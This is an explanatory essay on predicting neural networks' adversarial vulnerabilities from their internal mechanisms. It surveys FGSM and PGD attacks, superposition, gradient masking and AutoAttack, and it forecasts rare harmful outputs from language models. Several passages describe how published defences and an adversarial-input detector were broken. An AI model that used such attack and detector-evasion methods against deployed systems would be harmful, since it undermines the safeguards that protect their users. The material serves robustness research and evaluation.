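# Predicting a neural network's adversarial vulnerabilities from its internal mechanisms

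## Adversarial examples and what it means to know a network's mechanism

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a neural network get it wrong, without changing the correct answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

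Researchers normally find such failures by attacking a network and counting its errors. The alternative is to predict where it will fail by studying how it works inside. Could anyone have predicted the gibbon error from GoogLeNet's weights, the numbers set during training, without running the attack?

A linear classifier's weights are enough to work out the most damaging small change to its input. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is $w \cdot x$. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when they add $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. This change is the same for every picture. With $n$ pixels and weights of average absolute value $m$, it raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For example, with ten thousand pixels, an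 average weight size of 0.1 and a step of 0.007, the score rises by 7, though no single pixel changes visibly.

Because GoogLeNet is not linear, Goodfellow and colleagues had to compute, for the particular photograph, a gradient, which lists how fast the network's error would grow as each pixel increased. They then shifted each pixel in the direction of its entry's sign, a procedure called the fast gradient sign method. The gradient comes from the weights, so in a loose sense the failure could be read from them, but Goodfellow and colleagues found it by running an attack. Predicting it from the mechanism would require a description of the network that implies the failure without running the attack.

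### Attacks and budgets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered by optimisation until a network misclassified them. An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a picture of something else, so every definition includes a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. The definition must also specify how to measure that change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each and changing one pixel by 1 both have an $\ell_2$ size of 1, but their $\ell_\infty$ sizes are 0.01 and 1. A network that withstands attacks under one norm may therefore be vulnerable to attacks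 under the other.

The budget also stands in for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. Nobody can compute the true label of an altered photograph, so researchers choose a budget small enough that a person would still see a panda. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it has to produce a label chosen beforehand.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks the weights and must work from the network's outputs or from a substitute model with a similar design and similar training data. A transfer attack is made on one model and then applied to another, and it transfers if it succeeds on the second model.

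The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x^t$ the altered input after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the weights. The loss $L$ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its sign shows only whether to raise or lower each pixel. The step size is $\alpha$. If a step moves a pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ moves it back to that limit. The attacker repeats this tens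 of times, often from several random starting points within the budget.

A single step of size $\varepsilon$ is again the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that this method was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that works. PGD searches harder but may still miss the most damaging input. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their conjecture is about typical networks and does not rule out a damaging input that such attacks miss.

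Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. Both qualifications belong to the number. A weak attack leaves it too high, and so does gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attacker. Adversarial training tries to raise it by training the model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write this as a game between two players:

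$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most on a given input. The outer minimization finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum.

### Features, superposition and interference

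None of this requires knowing how the network arrives at its answers. To explain how it does, researchers need a unit of description. A network computes in layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each number corresponds to a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them an awkward unit, so researchers prefer to speak of features.

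A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Examples are redness, a dog's snout, and a text being in French. The definition is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last definition and admit that it is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal requirement that turning the feature up or down must change the associated behaviour. This requirement is important for predicting attacks because an attacker gains nothing by moving activations along a direction that the network does not use.

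The linear representation hypothesis holds that a layer's activations are, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j.$$

The vector $h$ is the layer's activations, $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates that feature. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is represented as a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. They list counterexamples to the strong version and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Any forecast based on feature directions has the same limitation.

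A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) also require that some decoder can approximately recover each feature's activation, since otherwise the layer would merely have lost information. They give the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Each score comes from a readout vector, the row of the final weight matrix for that class, and 1,000 readout vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions. The case for superposition inside large language models is less settled. Barez and colleagues still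 consider it a hypothesis there, because neurons that respond to a mixture of things can also arise in other ways.

The price of superposition is interference. Suppose every $v_j$ has length one, and the network reads feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto its direction. Then

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true activation. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $v_j$. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can look for combinations of features that never occur in ordinary inputs and that make the sum large.

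Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how interference can cause an error. Feature A is an arrow of length one pointing east, B is one pointing north, and C is one pointing north-east, halfway between them. A and B do not interfere, but each overlaps with C by about 0.71. The network answers with the feature that has the highest reading, and the correct answer is the feature that is most active in the input. When A is at 1 and the others are at 0, the readings are 1 for A, 0.71 for C and 0 for B, so the network is right. Raising B to 0.5 leaves A as the most active feature, with a reading of 1, but increases C's reading to 1.06. The network then answers C, even though C is not present in the input.

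Whether this kind of attack can succeed depends on the angles between the arrows as well as the crowding. If the same three arrows are 120 degrees apart, each reading equals its feature's true activation minus half the sum of the other two. The order of the readings then always matches the order of the true activations, so no attack of this kind can succeed. A network's feature geometry is the set of angles and lengths that relate its feature directions.

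### Finding the parts of a real network

On paper someone has drawn the arrows. In a real network one can copy the readout vectors straight from the last weight matrix, which is why Stevinson and colleagues chose to work there, but for the layers before it the directions have to be estimated from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, several times longer than $h$ itself, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from them. Training minimises

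$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Neither term guarantees that the dictionary contains the directions the network uses. Barez and colleagues report that learned features can duplicate or absorb one another, and that many may have no causal role.

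Features describe what a layer represents, but not how the network computes with it. To explain the computation, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components claimed to carry out a particular task. Formally, a circuit is part of the network's computational graph, where nodes are components or features and edges show how information flows between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability over a collection of inputs, while others trace the path behind one answer to one input. A single-input trace gives little basis for predicting what the network does on other inputs unless the same path recurs there.

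In their survey, Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the activations, the units they break down into, and the operations that together produce a behaviour. They ask that claims about a mechanism rest on intervention, such as deleting a component and watching what changes. Knowledge of a mechanism comes in degrees. An analyst may know only a network's readout vectors, have a dictionary of features for one layer, or understand the full algorithm of a small model. Every white-box attacker has the network's weights, but having the weights does not by itself provide any of this knowledge. Barez and colleagues also warn that an identified pathway may be only one of several that contribute to a behaviour. This is a serious concern for predicting vulnerabilities, because an attacker can use a pathway that the analyst missed.

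### Four things one might predict

"Predicting a network's vulnerabilities" can mean several different tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the rest.

The coarsest prediction is which of several models is weaker. In the drawings above, we can tell from the angles that the network with C squeezed between A and B is open to attack and the evenly spaced one is not. This might be enough for someone choosing which of two networks to deploy, but it doesn't identify which inputs are vulnerable.

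A second task is to predict which inputs to a single model will fail first. In the crowded drawing, the network correctly classifies both an input with only A at 1 and an input with A at 1 and B at 0.3. But on the mixed input, C's reading is already 0.92 and A's is 1, so a much smaller perturbation will make the network misclassify it.

Then there is the change itself: which pixels, in which direction, and towards which wrong answer. For a purely linear network, Stevinson and colleagues derive the best $\ell_2$ change for turning class $j$ into class $k$. It is proportional to

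$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that maps inputs to activations and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the two readout vectors. Applied to the crowded drawing, with A as the true class and C as the target, the formula lowers A a little, raises C by the same amount, and raises B more than twice as much as either. B is neither the right answer nor the wrong one the attacker is after. Without the geometry that would look arbitrary.

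The last question is how large the change must be. For a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues defined this as the $\ell_2$ length of the shortest change that makes the network output that label. In the crowded drawing, the shortest change that turns A into C is about 0.36 for the pure input and 0.10 for the mixed one. In a deep network the exact value is hard to compute, and attacks give only an upper bound. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 or less, but a failed attack at 0.5 doesn't show that the minimum is larger.

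The required size is the most informative of these. Someone who knew it for every input and every wrong label could order the inputs by it and calculate robust accuracy against a perfect attacker at any budget $\varepsilon$, by counting the correctly classified inputs whose minimum lies above $\varepsilon$. Those accuracies would then rank the models. None of these inferences works in reverse, so a correct ranking of ten networks, for example, does not give the required size for any input.

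### Prediction and explanation after the event

To explain a failure after it has happened, researchers can compare GoogLeNet's activations on the two panda pictures, pick out the features that differ most, and name them as the cause. They may be right, and they can test the explanation by restoring those features to their values on the original picture and checking whether the network's output returns to "panda". But they chose the features knowing the outcome. In a layer with thousands of features, some will have shifted towards "gibbon" whatever the real cause was, so researchers can nearly always find a plausible explanation.

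An advance prediction is a statement of what will fail, made before anyone attacks the model. It may draw on attacks against other models, but it may not be revised to fit the results it is supposed to predict. For the panda, it would have had to specify at least one of the four things above before anyone tested GoogLeNet, and it could have been wrong.

Explanation and prediction can be stages of the same work. Goodfellow and colleagues began their linear account as an explanation, since others had already found adversarial examples and nobody knew why they existed. They then hypothesized that easily computed changes, worked out as if a deep network were linear, would also cause errors in the real network. This could have proved false. The hypothesis concerned the kind of change that would succeed, and it did not imply that the network would label this panda a gibbon rather than some other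 animal.

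## What attack testing shows and what a prediction must add

For most networks, the only practical way to check a prediction is to attack the model. If the attack turns a correctly classified photograph into an error within the budget, the weakness is real, whatever later experiments find. If it fails, we know only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the resulting asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one way past a defence, and a defender, who has to show that no attack can succeed.

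*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays manageable as the network grows. An attack gives an upper bound. Suppose one attack makes the network misclassify 400 of 1,000 photographs, so that robust accuracy is at most 60%. A second attack succeeds on only 350, but 100 of those had survived the first. Together the attacks succeed on 500, which lowers the bound to 50%. Formal verification gives a lower bound, though often one far below the true value.

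We test predictions by comparing them with the results of attacks. If a weak attack makes a fragile network look robust, a correct prediction of its failures will look wrong. This is a practical risk, because for several years researchers regularly published robust accuracies that were much too high.

### How fragile networks came to look robust

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's inventors argued that it resisted white-box attackers, but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the inventors had set.

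PGD uses the gradient to search for damaging inputs, and the seven defences made the gradient a poor guide in different ways. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others made random choices on each run, so a single gradient applied only to that run. The rest put the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrank almost to zero or became extremely large. Damaging inputs still existed in every case, but PGD could no longer find them.

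One example is thermometer encoding, which replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent on the pixels no longer works. The inventors therefore wrote their own attack for the encoded values and also used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they reported 80% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

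Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's output but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% in the same study for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the result worse because its inventors had trained the network only against a weak attack.

The inventors could have noticed the problem in their own results. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that survived the white-box attack. An attacker who has the weights should never do worse than one who lacks them. Athalye and colleagues list other results that a properly working attack cannot produce:

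- one large gradient step succeeds more often than many small ones;
- random search finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed;
- a larger budget does not bring more successes;
- an attack with no budget at all still leaves some inputs correctly classified.

Any of these points to a fault in the attack rather than a strength in the network. Their absence does not rule out masking, since Athalye and colleagues do not claim that the list covers every case.

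Another of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack over a larger set of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced accuracy to zero.

Their main recommendation was to test every new defence against an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers took this up quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three major conferences. Some of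 the defences' inventors had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without asking how to adapt it to the new one.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which activations are kept, and the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the inventors had used, and saw the loss fluctuate wildly. They then plotted the loss around ordinary photographs and found flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps. A gradient taken on a plateau gives no information about the loss beyond its edge. They reasoned that averaging over a wider neighbourhood would work, so they estimated each step of the attack from 20,000 random perturbations. This reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

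Another defence was meant to detect adversarial inputs by adding random noise to a picture and rejecting the picture if its scores then shifted unusually far towards another class. PGD tends to produce pictures that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest successful change produce pictures abnormally close to the boundary between two classes. The scores of both kinds shift under noise, and the detector's inventors reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, both with and without noise. These pictures fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of them. The detector had been picking up by-products of particular attacks, and a method for predicting vulnerability can fail in the same way if its designers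 fit it to the results of a single attack.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is a practical problem because few inventors attack their own defenses as skillfully or persistently as an outsider would. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning.

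It consists of four attacks, two of which are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can leave it stuck. The new versions begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point found so far. The two differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

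Here $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability it computes from the scores, and $y$ is the correct class. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and its only rival scores 5. Then $p_y$ is about 0.993, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any input, so the network is exactly as vulnerable. But the rival's probability is now about $e^{-500}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Both terms are then zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

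For the other version, Croce and Hein devised a loss that ignores such rescaling:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, and the factor cancels. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at one chosen wrong class at a time. The remaining two attacks work on other principles. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack searches at random using only the network's scores. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. The variety matters: on one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy attack alone left 79.67% of inputs correctly classified, while the full set left 40.22%.

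Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's inventors had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than that of the inventors, who had restarted PGD 180 times.

The corrections also changed the models' ranking. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.04% for a network by Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack reduced these figures to 26.93% and 44.04%, respectively. If someone had correctly predicted from the two mechanisms that the first network was weaker, the prediction would have seemed wrong when checked against the published figures.

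RobustBench publicly ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which its maintainers run on every submission. They exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input, because standard attacks tend to fail on these even when the models are not robust. They also raise a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. A model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted this rule. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, it fell to 7.40%.

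The ranking has since grown. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's four lists, still tested with AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, whereas the leader in Croce and colleagues' paper kept 66.56%. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count date from 2018 to 2024, so the 75.28% figure describes the field only up to 2024. It is also still an upper bound, because the better attacks and adaptive evaluations that RobustBench's maintainers invite to complement their standard test could lower it.

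### Forecasting rare failures from samples

All these methods search for a damaging input. A developer may also want to know how often a model will fail in ordinary use, when it will receive far more queries than any test can cover. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this rate by extrapolating from a small sample of queries. Their method doesn't use the model's internal workings, so it is a useful baseline for forecasts that do.

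A language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refused in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and testers can measure this probability even though no failure has occurred. Among many queries, the few with the highest probabilities account for much of the danger.

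Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that for rare enough queries the scores follow a straight line:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b,$$

where $\psi(n)$ is the score that corresponds to $Q(n)$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to larger $n$. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives this straight line. That the scores follow the Gumbel rather than one of the others is an assumption, though Jones and colleagues give reasons for it.

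Suppose, as an invented example, that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.0003, which is about $e^{-8}$, and the one-in-1,000 query has 0.018, about $e^{-4}$. The exponent has halved while $n$ grew tenfold. If the line continues, the exponent will halve again with each tenfold increase, giving the one-in-10,000 query a probability of $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and the one-in-100,000 query $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. So even if the worst query in a test of 1,000 succeeds less than 2% of the time, the line would predict that a deployment with 100,000 queries will contain one that succeeds more than a third of the time.

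Jones and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Claude from 2024 and their base models, using 100,000 machine-written queries for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

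They also compared it with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the line and 2.4 for the bell curve. The line underestimated the danger in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%, and an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line's average error is large even though its forecasts are usually within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that fell outside that range must have been wrong by at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors stayed below 0.02.

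In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method has two limits that a mechanistic forecast might overcome. It predicts how bad the worst of $n$ queries will be, without identifying the query or explaining why it works. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, in which case the fitted line no longer applies. They also tested the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the sample. Within those limits, the method sets a demanding standard, since a theory of the model's internal features would have to predict how often it misbehaves under ordinary use better than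 a straight line through ten points does.

### What to ask of an advance prediction

The forecaster has to fix the prediction before anyone attacks the model, or it becomes an explanation after the event. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data in machine learning, which researchers are supposed to use only after a model is finished. Likewise, a forecaster who revises a prediction after seeing results needs fresh inputs or a fresh model to test it on. Tramèr and colleagues came fairly close to this standard. They noted from the published papers and code why each defence might fail, then attacked, and reported on all the defences they had initially selected. However, they formed their successful hypothesis about k-Winners-Take-All after a first round of PGD attacks.

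The prediction should also specify the model, the input, the change and its size, or make clear which of these it leaves open. "This network is fragile because its features overlap" is compatible with nearly any result. A testable prediction would be "At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, this change will make this network classify this photograph as a gibbon." Athalye and colleagues similarly ask people who propose defences to state an accuracy, a norm, a budget and what the attacker knows.

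Even a specific and correct forecast may owe nothing to the mechanism. To find out, we have to compare it with predictions that anybody could make cheaply. The most important combines the score margin, which is the gap between the correct class and a rival, with the input gradient. If the network were linear, the $\ell_\infty$ change needed to close the gap between class $y$ and class $k$ would be

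$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_k)\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With a margin of 2 and a sum of 400, the predicted size is 0.005. The signs of the gradient's entries give the change itself. One pass forwards and one backwards through the network therefore yield an input, a change and a size, with no idea of what any feature means.

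A forecast of which wrong answer an attack will produce has to be more accurate than one based on the clean confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other one on ordinary inputs. If the network often mistakes cats for dogs, for example, the table is enough to predict that attacks will turn cats into dogs. Croce and colleagues found that a class's accuracy on ordinary photographs is generally a good guide to its robust accuracy. Deer are an exception in models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which lose far more accuracy on deer than this pattern suggests. Models trained to resist $\ell_2$ attacks do not show this extra loss. Predicting this difference from the models' internal mechanisms would have added information that the confusion matrix could not provide.

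There are equally simple comparisons for forecasts about changes and about whole models. Someone who names a damaging direction should also try random directions of the same size, because these do damage on some networks too. Tramèr and colleagues describe a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand random perturbations, because its scores varied so much from run to run. Someone who ranks models should check whether the ranking does more than separate those with adversarial training from those without. Ordinary accuracy alone can be a clue to which models had that training. According to Bunzel, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ list score about 7.6 points lower on unaltered photographs, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

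The way we score a forecast can also make it look better than it is. Suppose an attack at a chosen budget breaks 950 of a network's 1,000 test inputs. A forecaster who predicted that all of them would break is right 95% of the time, but that forecast doesn't distinguish one input from another. A second forecaster calls 100 inputs safe, and 40 of those survive. She is wrong about the 60 that broke and about 10 survivors she expected to break, so her accuracy is only 93%, even though she found 40 of the 50 survivors. Picking 100 inputs at random would have found about five.

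Failure is so common at this budget that a forecaster can score well on accuracy by predicting that every input will fail. A fairer test is to have the forecaster rank the inputs by the budget at which each one fails. We can then take pairs of inputs that fail at different budgets and count how often the forecast ranks the more fragile one first. Predicting that every input will fail gives no order, so it does no better than chance on this test. A ranking is also more useful because it applies at every budget. The measured order is imperfect because an attack may overestimate the failure budget more for some inputs than for others.

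A forecast should say where the model is safe as well as where it will fail. A forecast that lists only failures can't be proved wrong on the other inputs, which are the ones a user wants to rely on. A failed attack does little to confirm a claim of safety, just as it does little to confirm a defence, so the forecast has to be tested with an adaptive attack designed against it. The attacker learns which features the analyst examined and looks for a change that causes an error without altering the readings of those features. Tramèr and colleagues defeated the noise detector in much this way. If such an attack fails too, the claim is more credible, though only a proof from the weights could settle it.

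A forecast that succeeds for one network and one attack may do so by coincidence, so it should also hold for models and attacks that played no part in developing it. Croce and colleagues worry that some attacks had become overfitted to two well-known models because researchers had tested on them so often. Prediction methods could overfit in the same way. When RobustBench was published, every network in its library was a ResNet variant, so a pattern found there may be specific to that family. Athalye and colleagues note that training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives only limited protection when the attacker measures change differently, so a forecast that works for $\ell_\infty$ changes needs a separate test for $\ell_2$.

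Finally, the forecast should take less work than attacking the network or cover more cases. For an image that no attack succeeds on, AutoAttack makes 19 gradient-based runs of 100 iterations each, followed by 5,000 queries to the network, which is a modest amount of computing. If an analyst has to train a sparse autoencoder and interpret thousands of features before making any forecast, the effort is worthwhile only if it applies to many inputs or models, or finds failures that attacks miss. Wider coverage is possible in principle. For the linear classifier, an analyst can use the weights to work out the worst change even for pictures that nobody has tested.

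## Small networks whose features are known

When a prediction about a real image classifier fails, the theory may be wrong or the analyst's list of features may be incomplete, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers can remove this doubt by training small networks on synthetic data whose features they choose. They decide how often each feature is active and read the features' directions from the trained weights. For some of these networks, they can also compute the correct answer after any change to the input, which is not possible for photographs.

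### Counting features

Elhage and colleagues built such networks to study superposition and used them for a short experiment on adversarial examples. Each network is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

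$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The matrix $W$ compresses the $n$ features into $m$ activations, and its column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Its transpose maps the activations back to estimates of the features. The bias $b$ shifts each estimate and the ReLU replaces negative estimates with zero, so together they can remove small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

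Sparsity controls the amount of superposition. If all features are always active, the network represents only as many as it has dimensions. If they are rarely active, they seldom interfere with one another, and the network represents more. A feature's direction has length about 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared weights, $\|W\|_F^2$, roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by the number of dimensions, $m$, gives the features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2 / m$.

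Superposition lets an attacker change the network's reading of feature $i$ through other features. If we ignore the ReLU and the bias, this reading is row $i$ of the matrix $W^{\top}W$ multiplied by the input. Without superposition the row is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and an attacker can change the reading only by changing the feature itself. With superposition it looks more like $(1, c, -c, c, \dots)$, where the small entries are interference. The best change within an $\ell_2$ budget is parallel to this row, so it raises feature $i$ and changes every other feature slightly, in proportion to its overlap with feature $i$. The reading then moves by the budget times the row's length. With 300 overlaps of 0.1, for example, the length is $\sqrt{1 + 300 \times 0.01} = 2$, so the same budget moves the reading twice as far as it would without superposition.

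Elhage and colleagues computed this attack for every feature and kept the most harmful one, limiting the perturbation to a tenth of the average input's length. They had first tried gradient descent, but with very sparse features the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, so the gradient is little help in finding an attack, a problem known as gradient masking. The attack computed from the weights worked better here than the one found by gradient descent. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

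Some of that close tracking follows from arithmetic. If the represented features all have length 1 and spread evenly through the space, the squared length of every row of $W^{\top}W$ equals the number of features per dimension. The squared error the attack causes in the reading it targets must then grow in proportion to that number, except where the ReLU changes the result. The experiment shows that training produces networks of roughly this kind. But the attack and the number of features per dimension both come from the same matrix, so their agreement is a weak test of whether that number predicts the effects of other attacks.

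In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment and added a more independent attack. They trained 30 autoencoders, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, at sparsity levels that left 10% to 100% of the features active. With the weight-derived attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

Gorton and Lewis write the measure as $\|W\|_F^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of features, 100. As written, it could hardly exceed 1, yet they treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition. Elhage and colleagues divide by $m$, the number of hidden dimensions. Gorton and Lewis also use $n$ for the number of dimensions elsewhere in their paper, so this looks like a notation error rather than a different measure.

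For their main results, they added a little random noise to the input and then took one gradient step to increase the network's total error. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except that it fell when the autoencoders settled into arranging their features in antipodal pairs, even though they were then representing more features than before. In an antipodal pair, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. These autoencoders use this arrangement over a range of sparsities.

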